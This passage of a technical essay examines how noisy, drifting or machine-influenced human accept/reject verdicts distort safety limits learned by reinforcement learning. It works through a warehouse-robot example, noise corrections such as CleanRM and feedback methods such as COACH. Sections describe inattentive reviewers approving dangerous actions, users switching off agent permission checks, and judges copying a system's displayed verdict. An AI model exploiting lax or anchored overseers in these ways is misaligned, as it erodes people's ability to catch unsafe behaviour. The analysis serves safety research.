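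A simpler reason may also follow from the formula. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of good runs, an estimator that fits the labels gives even a flawless run a 0.9 probability of being acceptable. The surrogate cost of that run is $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105, which uses up the whole allowance. If the judge wrongly rejects 20%, the cost is 0.223, more than twice the allowance.

Hopper does not fit this account. Its average cost was already above the threshold at 5% noise, although Low and colleagues describe costs as "near or below" the threshold for noise up to 10%. The results varied a lot between seeds (the standard deviation at 5% was 20.6), so the true average could be lower.

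At 20%, the policies exceeded the threshold on average in three of the four tasks, and results varied much more between seeds. On CarRun the standard deviation rose from 4.8 to 35.7, so some policies must have been far over the limit, and an engineer who trains only one could get one of those. The formula does not predict this because it assumes that the estimator fits the acceptance rates perfectly. With 1,000 noisy runs, the estimator probably also marks the wrong steps as unsafe, and a policy that avoids those steps can be both slow and unsafe.

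The small test with a human annotator adds little on this question. Each method's percentage is based on 30 runs, 10 per seed, which the annotator scored without knowing which method had produced them. Nobody measured how often the annotator made mistakes.

Li and colleagues tested their method, PbCRL, with 5%, 10% and 30% of the preference labels corrupted in two tasks, a robot navigation task called Goal and a highway driving task. They compared the learned and true cost distributions using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much rearranging it takes to turn one distribution into the other. On Goal, PbCRL's distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 24.5, 36.8 and 82.8 as the noise increased. The standard model's distance rose from 42.7 to 79.6, so PbCRL had lost its advantage at 30% noise. In the driving task, PbCRL's distance rose only from 5.9 to 9.4, which Li and colleagues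 attribute to the clear boundaries on a highway, such as lane lines.

They did not report how safely the policies behaved after training on noisy labels, and the distance is a poor substitute. With clean labels on Goal, the standard model had a distance of 42.7, and its policy exceeded the limit of 20 with an average cost of 27.0. Chirra and colleagues' method had a larger distance, 68.1, but its policy was much too cautious, with a cost of 8.2. A large distance therefore shows that the learned limit is wrong, but not whether it is too loose or too strict.

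### False alarms in one-bit warnings

A language model can also learn from noisy verdicts without changes to its weights. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), a model plans routes through small grid worlds and receives a one-bit warning after each dangerous step. Every few attempts, it reviews the warnings and rewrites a short list of safety rules in plain English, which it follows in the next attempts.

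Gallego added false alarms to between 5% and 50% of the harmless steps and never removed a genuine warning, so $a$ varied (per step instead of per run) and $f$ stayed at 0. With false alarms on half of all harmless steps, the average safety score over five environments fell by 15%. In two environments it did not fall. In one of these, the only dangerous act is pressing a button that disables the agent's off switch. A warning appears every time the agent presses it, which makes the genuine warnings easy to tell from scattered false ones.

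The model had been told that warnings might sometimes be wrong, but not how often. Some of the rules it wrote accounted for this, such as treating an action as dangerous only if a warning appeared in at least two attempts for the same action in the same place.

In the worst case, a world with a punishing tile on the short route, the score fell from 41 to 17 once false alarms reached 20%. The agent had gone back to crossing the tile, so the false alarms made it less safe here rather than more cautious. Route length may partly explain this. At that rate, the nine-step safe route triggers 1.8 false alarms on average, while the three-step short route triggers about 1.4 warnings, including the genuine one, so an agent that simply counted warnings would prefer the short route.

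Chance could also explain the drop. In the main experiments, which had no false alarms, final scores in this world ranged from 17 to 41 across three seeds. On a race track, the agent did badly with 5% false alarms but recovered when the rate was higher. Gallego suggests that a few false alarms mislead the model while many prompt it to start filtering them, but with so few attempts this result could be chance too.

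Gallego did not test missed warnings but expects them to do more harm than false alarms, because the model can compare a false alarm with other attempts but has nothing to examine when a warning is missed.

### Errors near the limit

All three tests added errors regardless of how close a case was to the limit, but people make most of their errors on close cases. An operator may mistake 1.05 m/s for 0.95 m/s but is unlikely to mistake 1.5 m/s for 0.5 m/s.

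Suppose the operator's true limit is 1.0 m/s, but the operator estimates speed by eye, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. If passes are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, the operator gets about 8% of the verdicts wrong. If the same share of verdicts were instead flipped at random, the limit would be easy to find, because the acceptance rate would drop from 92% to 8% at 1.0 m/s. A robot could drive at 1.0 m/s and still meet a 90% acceptance target. When the operator judges by eye, the acceptance rate falls gradually and is 50% at 1.0 m/s. A robot that made all its passes at one speed would have to slow down to 0.87 m/s to reach 90%.

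Training makes this worse because reward pushes the robot towards the limit. For a robot whose passes all lie between 0.9 and 1.0 m/s, the same operator wrongly rejects about 32%, four times the error rate over the full range. Measuring the operator's errors on varied runs before training would therefore underestimate their error rate on the trained policy's runs. Choosing which runs to label by the estimator's uncertainty, as TraCeS does, probably has a similar effect, since Low and colleagues found that the estimator's predictions varied most near the threshold.

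Some indirect evidence suggests that accuracy near the limit matters. When the researchers spaced the labels 100 steps apart instead of 20, the cost on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, rose from 22.6 to 28.0 and the reward fell from 1,657 to 1,380. On Ant, both figures improved slightly. The researchers' explanation is that a good Walker2d policy operates close to the limit, where small errors in assigning blame change what the policy does. However, that experiment made the labels sparser, not wrong. None of the three noise tests compared random flips with the same number of errors near the limit, so the size of the difference in practice is unknown.

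### Corrections that need the error rates

If an engineer knows $a$ and $f$, the simplest correction is to run the formula backwards:

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-a-f}.$$

If 82% of runs are labelled acceptable and both error rates are 10%, the true share of acceptable runs is 90%. The engineer could therefore lower the target for labelled acceptance from 90% to 82% and get the policy they wanted.

The labels alone cannot justify that change, because an acceptance rate of 82% fits two cases equally well. In the first, 90% of the policy's runs are acceptable and the judge errs one time in ten. In the second, 82% are acceptable and the judge never errs. If the engineer assumes the first case when the second is true, the policy may produce 18% unacceptable runs instead of 10%. To be safe, an engineer should assume a low $a$ and a high $f$, because both keep the target high.

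Adjusting the target corrects the overall rate, but the estimator still learns from wrong labels on individual runs. Noise-corrected losses change the penalty for each label instead. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, derive such penalties from the requirement that, averaged over the judge's errors, each run should receive the penalty that a correct label would have given it. Write $L_A$ for the ordinary penalty when the label is an acceptance and $L_R$ for the penalty when it is a rejection. The corrected penalties are

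$$\tilde L_A = \frac{(1-f)\,L_A - a\,L_R}{1-a-f}, \qquad \tilde L_R = \frac{(1-a)\,L_R - f\,L_A}{1-a-f}.$$

If both error rates are 10% and the estimator gives a run a 95% chance of being acceptable, the corrected penalty is −0.32 when the judge accepts the run and 3.36 when the judge rejects it. The uncorrected penalties are about 0.05 and 3.00. If the run really is acceptable, the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so the average corrected penalty is $0.9\times(-0.32) + 0.1\times 3.36$, or about 0.05, the same as the uncorrected penalty for a correct label.

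The correction magnifies chance variation in the labels because it divides by $1-a-f$. It multiplies differences by 1.25 when both rates are 10%, and by 5 when both are 40%. When $a+f$ reaches 1, the judge accepts good and bad runs equally often, so the labels contain no information to recover. The corrected penalty for an accepted run also keeps falling as the estimator's confidence approaches 100%, so a flexible network can lower its penalty by becoming overconfident about the particular runs in its training data.

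In 2024, robust direct preference optimisation applied the same idea to language models that learn directly from pairs of answers, one preferred and one not. It uses the same annotator error rate for every pair, and someone has to supply that rate.

### Judging the same run more than once

Taking the majority of repeated verdicts on each run reduces labelling errors, even when the error rate is unknown. If a judge errs on 10% of runs and the errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the judge errs on 20%, the majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time, so even a policy whose runs are all acceptable would just miss a 90% target. With five verdicts the error rate falls to 5.8%, and a policy can meet the target if about 95% of its runs are acceptable.

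Independent verdicts on the same run are hard to get. If a camera angle hides how close the robot came to someone, the operator will probably make the same mistake on every replay, and so will a colleague who watches the same video. An operator who remembers the first verdict may also repeat it. For runs almost exactly at the limit, each verdict is close to random, so the majority verdict is too.

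A majority vote also discards the fact that the verdicts were split. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses this information. Several annotators give each action a numerical reward, and the program reduces the reward for actions on which they disagree. It also reduces the reward where several copies of its value estimate differ, which tends to happen in unfamiliar situations. This weakens the policy's incentive to choose actions whose value is uncertain.

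Singha tested this with three simulated annotators and reports almost no safety violations when their ratings contained 10% to 30% random noise, while violations under the other methods rose steadily with the noise. The method assumes that annotators disagree most where the reward is most wrong. Independent random noise fits that assumption well, but the assumption fails when all the annotators miss the same hazard, because their agreement makes a bad reward look reliable.

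### A small set of clean labels

A more direct way to learn the error rates is to have someone check a few cases carefully. Pan and colleagues use the resulting clean labels to estimate a separate pair of error rates for each case, because some cases are harder to judge than others. They designed their two-stage method, CleanRM, for language models.

In the first stage, a network predicts $a$ and $f$ for each prompt and answer. The program uses these rates to estimate the true labels from the noisy ones. It then uses optimal transport to pair these estimates with clean labels on similar prompts and answers, and adjusts the predicted rates until the two sets match as closely as possible. The second stage uses the corrected penalties to train a reward model, which scores answers.

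Pan and colleagues tested it on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest. Each label's chance of being flipped depended on how a model trained on the clean labels had scored that case. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explained. A model that always predicts the average scores 0.

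| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all cases | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| A pair of rates for each case (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement came from using separate rates. However, the version with one rate also assumed that wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections were equally common, which may explain part of its poor result.

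Using a larger model did not make up for the lack of correction. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers, an uncorrected reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.673, while a corrected one built on the 8-billion version scored 0.776. CleanRM also needed few clean labels. On the same dataset, its score stayed above 0.80 even at the highest noise level with a fifth of the clean set, about 1% of the training data.

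Pan and colleagues then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models, and tested those on three collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Another model judged whether each answer was safe. The share of safe answers was:

| Language model and test | No correction | Best rival method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 66.5% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
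| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 28.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 52.2% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FFT | 39.9% | 55.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAN | 46.3% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

This is the best evidence so far that correcting noisy labels makes the resulting policy safer and does not just improve the model that scores it. The gains over no correction were large in all six comparisons. But the test counted refusals as safe and did not score helpfulness, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. It also didn't include a policy trained only on clean labels, which would have shown how much of the damage from noise remained.

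Other methods don't require clean labels. Neural networks tend to learn clear patterns before they memorise individual errors, so some methods drop examples whose labels the network still predicts poorly, on the assumption that those labels are probably wrong. One such method, Co-teaching, reached 0.685 on PKU-SafeRLHF, slightly better than no correction. Pan and colleagues point out that these methods can also discard correct labels on difficult cases. This is a serious drawback for a safety limit, because difficult cases are often close to the limit.

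Clean labels can teach the wrong limit when the limit depends on personal tolerance. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples of noise, an annotator chooses between an answer that gives practical help and one that offers sympathy. Both answers are reasonable, but Pan and colleagues treat the practical one as truly better, so an annotator who prefers the sympathetic one counts as mistaken. Similarly, if a safety expert supplied the clean labels for the warehouse, the program would learn the expert's limit and treat the operator's different tolerance as error. To learn the operator's own limit, the program would need clean labels from the operator, perhaps given on slow replays that display the speed.

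### When the errors have a trend

Now suppose the operator makes no slips, but their tolerance falls from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s over 1,000 judgements, as in the original example. By the operator's final standard, every pass faster than 0.7 m/s is unacceptable, so every earlier acceptance of such a pass looks wrongful. For passes spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.0 m/s, $f$ is close to 100% at the start, 50% halfway through and close to 0 at the end, while $a$ is 0 throughout.

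An engineer who put the average value of $f$, 50%, into the formula or the corrected penalties would treat all acceptances alike. But for passes in this range, nearly every acceptance from the first few judgements is out of date, while nearly every one from the last few is still valid. For example, the operator accepts passes at 0.75 m/s for the first 833 judgements and rejects them afterwards, so with judgements spread evenly over the period, about 83% of the labels for these passes are acceptances. The corrected penalties reduce this to about 67%, so the estimator would still consider such a pass more likely acceptable than not, although the operator now rejects it every time.

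Repeated verdicts do not reveal a change in standards if they are collected close together. If three verdicts from the same afternoon agree, the label records that afternoon's standard. Singha's method would find no disagreement and would treat the label as fully reliable, however old it was.

The result of training with a clean set depends on when someone collected the set. If the operator checked the clean cases in the first week, CleanRM would treat the later, stricter verdicts as wrongful rejections and correct the limit back towards 1.0 m/s. Recent clean labels work better, because the method can learn from them that acceptances of fast passes are often wrong. But it estimates error rates from the case alone, without using the label's date. At 0.75 m/s, $f$ is 83%, so the correction multiplies chance variation by six. Just above 0.7 m/s, where the new limit lies, almost all the stored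 labels are acceptances that no longer hold, so $f$ is close to 1 and the correction breaks down. If the operator becomes stricter again, the clean set also goes out of date.

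## What a moving standard does to a learned limit

The warehouse operator's tolerance falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s. If training pools all 1,000 labels and ignores their dates, the robot learns the limit the operator held halfway through, which is now too high. If a judge becomes more lenient over time, the learned limit is too low. The robot can also cause some of the drift, because people judge what it does against how it usually behaves.

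### The limit in the pooled labels

Suppose that all 1,000 passes were between 0.7 and 1.0 m/s and that the robot used every speed in that range equally often throughout. The operator accepts a pass at speed $v$ until the tolerance drops below $v$, which happens after $(1.0-v)/0.0003$ judgements. Dividing by 1,000 gives the share of acceptances among all the labels at that speed:

$$\text{share accepted at } v = \frac{1.0-v}{0.3}.$$

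The share of passes accepted is 100% at 0.70 m/s, 50% at 0.85 and zero at 1.0. An estimator that fits these labels, and treats a pass as acceptable when it is more likely to be accepted than rejected, puts the limit at 0.85 m/s, but the operator now accepts nothing above 0.70.

A stricter target narrows the gap but does not close it. With a 90% target, a robot that made all its passes at one speed would slow to 0.73 m/s, where the pooled acceptance share is 90%. The estimator predicts 90% acceptance at that speed, but the operator rejects it too, so the true rate is zero.

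The learned limit lags behind the operator's tolerance from the beginning. After $n$ judgements, the pooled labels are evenly split at $1.0-0.00015\,n$ m/s, so the limit falls half as fast as the tolerance. The gap is 0.03 m/s after 200 judgements and 0.15 m/s after 1,000. If the tolerance then stays at 0.70 m/s and the speeds remain as varied as before, the limit needs another 1,000 judgements to catch up. Speeds just above 0.70 m/s were accepted throughout the first 1,000 judgements, and new rejections at those speeds have to outnumber the old acceptances.

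### From a small error to constant rejection

An engineer could easily underestimate this problem. Suppose the engineer compares the 0.85 m/s limit with the operator's current verdicts on passes with speeds spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s. The two disagree only between 0.70 and 0.85 m/s, so the limit matches the operator's verdict on 85% of passes.

But reward pushes the trained robot to the fastest speed that the limit allows, so it passes people at 0.85 m/s, and the operator rejects nearly every pass. An error that affected 15% of the varied passes affects almost all of the trained robot's passes.

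Some of the policies Low and colleagues trained also had average costs close to the hidden threshold of 25, with 24.1 on Walker2d and 22.4 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. If the judge had lowered the threshold to 20, both policies would have exceeded it on average. Others were further below the original threshold, such as two car-driving policies with average costs below 12.

Retraining on the robot's own passes helps, because the new labels are for the speeds where the limit is wrong. Suppose the estimator counts acceptances and rejections separately at each speed, and the robot always drives at the fastest speed with a majority of acceptances. Lowering the limit from 0.85 to 0.70 then takes about 250 rejections, instead of 1,000 labels at varied speeds. A network that generalises from one speed to the next might need fewer. But each rejection means that the robot drove near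 a walking person at a speed the operator judged too fast.

### When the judge becomes more lenient

If the operator's tolerance instead rises from 0.7 to 1.0 m/s over the same 1,000 judgements, the operator rejects a pass at 0.85 m/s for the first half of the period and accepts it for the second half. The pooled share of acceptances at each speed $v$ is again $(1.0-v)/0.3$, so the learned limit is still 0.85 m/s. Without dates, the two sets of labels are identical, although one operator wants the robot to slow down and the other would let it speed up.

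The robot is now slower than it needs to be, taking about 18% longer to pass each person than it would at 1.0 m/s. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same two outcomes when the surroundings change instead of the judge: a fixed constraint may become unsafe or too cautious.

Excessive caution is harder to notice than excessive speed, which draws rejections immediately. A robot that drives too slowly collects only acceptances, which look like success, and it gets no labels at 0.95 m/s unless it sometimes tries that speed.

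Letting the limit follow a more lenient judge can be much more dangerous than letting it lag, because the judge may simply have stopped paying attention. Suppose reviewers approve every safe action and refuse 17% of dangerous ones, the early-session rate in the experiment with a planted dangerous command. A policy can then reach a 90% acceptance rate even if 59% of its actions are dangerous. If reviewers refuse only 5%, the late-session rate, a policy whose every action is dangerous gets 95% approval. (These figures are only illustrative, since each tester saw a single dangerous command.)

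People can also turn a momentary approval into a lasting rule. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. 62% of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A user who clicks that button without reading the command also relaxes the limit for later commands.

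The leniency is sometimes justified because the system has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People may have intervened less only because they needed to less often, but inattention would also reduce interventions, so the count alone cannot distinguish the two.

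An engineer also can't assume that a lenient judge will become stricter again if violations return. In the blood-cell experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the novices who started with feedback then worked without it on a set in which half the cells were blast cells. They stayed as reluctant to report blast cells as before. Their criterion $c$ was 0.83 over the first 60 images and 0.91 over the last 60.

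### Feedback that depends on the learner's progress

So far the operator's tolerance has changed only with time. An older experiment shows that people's feedback can also depend on how well the learner has been doing. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. The workers gave feedback after every step, using a slider that ran from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward).

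The dog's behaviour was actually scripted. In the first two rounds, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and some a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the workers' feedback on the first step of that round, which was the same for everyone.

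Workers who had seen the bad dog gave the step an average of +9.8, while those who had seen the alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen the good dog gave it −10.8. On average, then, workers rewarded the same step if it improved on what they had seen before and punished it otherwise.

A moving standard can mislead a program that treats feedback as a fixed reward. The TAMER method estimates how much reward people give for each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once more for staying, it drove forward.

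Suppose the quick rewards added up to 10 for staying, while driving forward had earned 5. A single reward of 1 then lowers the estimate for staying towards 1. Once that estimate falls below 5, driving forward looks better, even though all the trainer's feedback on staying was praise.

Ordinary praise can have this effect because people give less of it over time. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, point out that a reward function rewards correct behaviour every time, whereas a trainer stops praising a learner that already behaves well. A program designed for a fixed reward may treat the drop in praise as a sign of worse behaviour.

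MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, treats feedback as a comparison with what the learner normally does. Reinforcement learning has a name for this comparison, the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total from following the current policy from the start. The action's advantage is $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about +3 when the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −5 once it nearly always takes the best. The advantage of the best action shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which matches the way trainers taper their praise.

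COACH uses the feedback $f$ in place of the advantage and adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_{\theta}\log \pi_{\theta}(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A weak reward for staying still therefore makes staying slightly more likely. The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, while TAMER managed only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers, however, and knew how to give the kind of feedback that suits COACH.

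The advantage only partly explains the dog experiment. A dog that always takes a detour is doing no better or worse than usual, so the detour's advantage should be about zero, but the workers gave it the lowest average rating. They seem to have compared the dog both with its past behaviour and with the route they wanted. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats human feedback as closer to an advantage than to a reward.

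Storing such feedback brings back the problem with pooled labels. Arumugam and colleagues' neural-network version of COACH saves past feedback and trains on it again. It corrects for any change in how likely the policy is to take a given action, but not for the trainer having compared that action with an older, worse policy. Early praise for a mediocre action can therefore keep affecting training after the trainer would have stopped giving that praise.

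COACH can also fail when feedback isn't an advantage. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) showed that COACH ignores the discount factor. In their example, one path gives a reward of 4 and then 10, and the other gives 10 immediately. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first path is worth 9, so the second is better. But if the trainer's feedback is the reward for each step, COACH totals the first path's rewards as 14 and prefers it.

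Shah and colleagues conclude that COACH also settles on a poor policy when a trainer marks each action as right or wrong, the feedback closest to accept/reject labels. Their argument is less convincing for this feedback, because a policy that always matches the trainer's choice is marked right at every step, however the steps are weighted. Their version, E-COACH, restores the discount, and they prove that it converges for rewards, right-or-wrong marks and advantages. The proof assumes the trainer applies each type of feedback consistently, so it does not cover a trainer whose aims change.

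Neither version learns a safety limit. If a robot always drives too fast, its usual speed has an advantage of zero, so a judge who gave pure advantage feedback would not object to that speed. A program that reads verdicts as comparisons can learn which way to improve, but not whether the result is acceptable.

### The loop between policy and judge

If a judge's standard depends on how the policy behaves, and training changes the policy in response to the judge's verdicts, the standard and the policy can keep changing each other. As training makes violations rare, the judge may start to count more behaviour as a violation, as people did in experiments with blue dots and unethical proposals. Training on the new rejections makes the policy more cautious still, and behaviour that was once ordinary starts to look risky.

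This loop is an inference from separate findings. In the experiments by Levari and colleagues and by MacGlashan and colleagues, people's answers did not change what they saw next. No published study appears to have tested the whole loop with human judges.

A simple model shows when it would stop. Suppose the operator's tolerance starts at 1.0 m/s and drops by $s$ m/s for every 1 m/s that the robot slows down. Suppose also that each round of training leaves the robot 0.05 m/s below the current tolerance, because it needs a margin to reach its target despite occasional wrong labels. If $x$ is how far the robot's speed has fallen below 1.0 m/s, then after the next round

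$$x_{\text{new}} = s\,x + 0.05.$$

For $s$ between 0 and 1, the robot's speed settles once it has fallen by $0.05/(1-s)$:

| Drop in tolerance per 1 m/s of slowing, $s$ | Final speed of the robot |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.90 m/s |
| 0.8 | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.9 | 0.50 m/s |
| 1 | loses 0.05 m/s every round and stops after 20 |

The learned speed limit keeps falling if the operator's tolerance falls at least as fast as the robot slows down. If tolerance falls more slowly, the limit settles, but possibly far below the speed the operator first accepted. For example, the robot could settle at 0.75 m/s with an operator who would originally have been content with 0.95 m/s.

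A more general version of this condition comes from research on models that change the data they later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it is already the best fit to the data it brings about, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable model need not be the best one overall. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a single stable model:

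$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is how much the data shift when the model changes slightly, $\gamma$ is how sharply the training penalty curves upward around its lowest point, and $\beta$ is how much the penalty's slope changes when the model or the data change. In this formula, $\gamma$ is not the discount factor. For a simple squared-error penalty, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon<1$, which corresponds to $s<1$ in the warehouse example.

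The theorem requires a bowl-shaped penalty with one lowest point. The penalty for a neural network generally doesn't have this shape, so the theorem cannot guarantee that a system like TraCeS will settle, though the system still might. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that some cases have no stable model. For example, an operator might become nervous when the robot drives faster than 0.8 m/s and then tolerate only 0.7 m/s, but relax when it drives more slowly and then tolerate 0.9 m/s. A robot that always matches the latest tolerance would alternate between 0.7 and 0.9 m/s indefinitely.

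Nobody has measured $s$ for a safety judge, and it may well be small. Lyu and colleagues review three studies in which people compared photographs of faces without feedback. When matches or mismatches became rare, one study found a shift towards reporting the rare kind more readily, one found a small shift and one found none. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a paper on whether the effect is universal, cites findings that it depends on social context. A judge who compares each pass with a fixed reference rather than with last week's passes should have an $s$ near zero.

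Judges may become more lenient as the robot improves if they get feedback or know how rare violations are. That makes $s$ negative and limits the retreat. At $s=-0.5$, the robot would settle at about 0.97 m/s. Trust may have a similar effect. In experiments in *When To Seek Help* (2024), people supervised a robot that collected objects, and most were more likely to intervene when their trust in it was low. A robot that performs well could therefore face fewer interventions, take more risks, make a visible mistake and lose trust again. This cycle limits the robot's risk-taking only if the operator notices the mistake.

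### Labels influenced by the machine's advice

A system can also influence its judge by showing its own verdict first. Jullian Parra, Del Pianta Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop Reinforcement Learning for Data Quality Monitoring in Particle Physics Experiments*, simulated this for particle detectors like those at CERN. Staff on rotating shifts inspect charts of the incoming data and mark them as normal or faulty. The researchers trained a program to do the same from the staff's labels, giving it a reward of +1 when its answer matched the label and −1 when it did not.

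In one experiment, simulated shifters got 30% of the labels wrong at random, but the program trained on those labels became more than 70% accurate. In the next, the shifters saw the program's answer and its confidence, and sometimes gave that answer instead of their own. A formula set the chance of copying at about 7% when the program's confidence was 65% and about 88% when it was 75%, with a maximum of 95%. The program still became more than 70% accurate.

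That result probably depends on the order of events. An untrained program gives low-confidence answers, so the shifters judge independently at first. By the time they start copying its answers, most of them are right.

The risk arises when the program is confident but wrong. An independent shifter would contradict a wrong answer 70% of the time, which gives that answer an average reward of −0.4. A shifter who copies the program 95% of the time contradicts it only 3.5% of the time, which raises the average reward to +0.93, so training reinforces the mistake. Jullian Parra and colleagues observe that if shifters always copied the program, it would stop learning.

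This could hide drift as well. If a screen told the warehouse operator that the robot considered 0.85 m/s acceptable, the operator might accept passes they would otherwise reject, and the labels would confirm the old limit. The detector study did not test this. When a separate experiment changed what normal data looked like, the program's accuracy fell and then recovered, but the shifters did not see its answers. Jullian Parra and colleagues expect shifters' biases to be the main difficulty in practice, and suggest that detector experts regularly check what counts as a normal chart under the shifters' labels.

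### Evidence from real operators

No published experiment appears to have trained a safety limit on real operators' accept/reject labels, tracked their tolerance as it drifted, and measured the effect on the policy. The measured losses come from simulations in which a program changes the preferences or the strictness.

The closest test with real people is *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), which reanalysed continuous ratings from 50 people who had each watched a program learn three computer games, for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen suspected that people reward exploration early on and later expect the program to pursue its goal. They found nearly identical moments, at least 100 steps apart, that the same person had rated very differently.

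Random noise could also have produced the inconsistent ratings in those examples. A second result is better evidence of change over time. Ji and Chen converted the ratings into comparisons between moments within the same five seconds, assuming that a person's standard hardly changes in that time. When they drew the comparisons from the whole session instead, the trained programs performed worse. Purely random errors would not explain this, because they would affect both kinds of comparison equally.

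Using short windows also improved on training directly from the ratings in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50, it did slightly worse in one game. But comparisons like these cannot locate a safety limit. The warehouse operator prefers a pass at 0.8 m/s to one at 0.9 m/s both before and after the tolerance falls, so the comparison stays correct, but we can't tell from it which of the two speeds is acceptable.

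*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied people supervising a mobile robot they could redirect. Novices intervened early, while intermediate and expert operators waited until the robot ran into an obstacle. An operator whose behaviour changed this way with experience would become more lenient, unlike the warehouse operator. But the study compared different people at one point in time, so it cannot show whether any of them had changed.

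## Measuring consistency and finding out who changed

Detecting drift requires good records. It also requires the operator to judge some cases more than once, because a change in the rejection rate could come from the operator, the robot or the warehouse.

### What to record with each verdict

Each label needs a date and a time of day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning, so their false alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. An engineer who compared early-morning labels from one week with late-morning labels from another could mistake this daily pattern for a lasting change.

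The record should also name the judge. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a labelling round in which a new annotator joined two returning ones. The new annotator marked 66.7% of items as stigmatising, while the returning ones marked 30.0% and 24.7%. If the labels were pooled without names, the new annotator's arrival would look like a sudden shift in the standard.

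The order of the cases matters because people compare each case with those they have just seen. It also helps to store the policy version and a recording of the run, with measurements such as speed, so that someone can judge the run again later.

Signs of effort include how long the operator spent on each verdict and whether they watched to the end. Simple attention checks are not enough. Mou and colleagues analysed a public set of image labels and found nine people who passed its attention checks even though their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. They could measure this drop only because each image had a correct answer.

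The most useful addition is a hidden repeat, a case the judge has already seen that is shown again later as if it were new.

### Agreement with oneself

A judge's self-agreement is the share of repeated cases that get the same verdict both times. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) calls this test-retest method standard but notes that the second round takes time and money.

Raw agreement can be misleading, because a judge who accepts nearly everything will agree with themselves most of the time even if they pay no attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

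$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge accepted and rejected cases each time. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose an operator judges 100 recorded passes in the first week and again in the sixth. The table shows three invented results:

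| | Accepted twice | Accepted, then rejected | Rejected, then accepted | Rejected twice | Raw agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter operator | 50 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 80% | 0.59 |
| Noisy operator | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 80% | 0.58 |
| Few rejections | 94 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 94% | −0.03 |

In the first row, the operator accepted 65% of passes the first time and 55% the second. Chance agreement is therefore $0.65\times0.55 + 0.35\times0.45 = 0.515$, and kappa is $(0.80-0.515)/(1-0.515)$, or 0.59.

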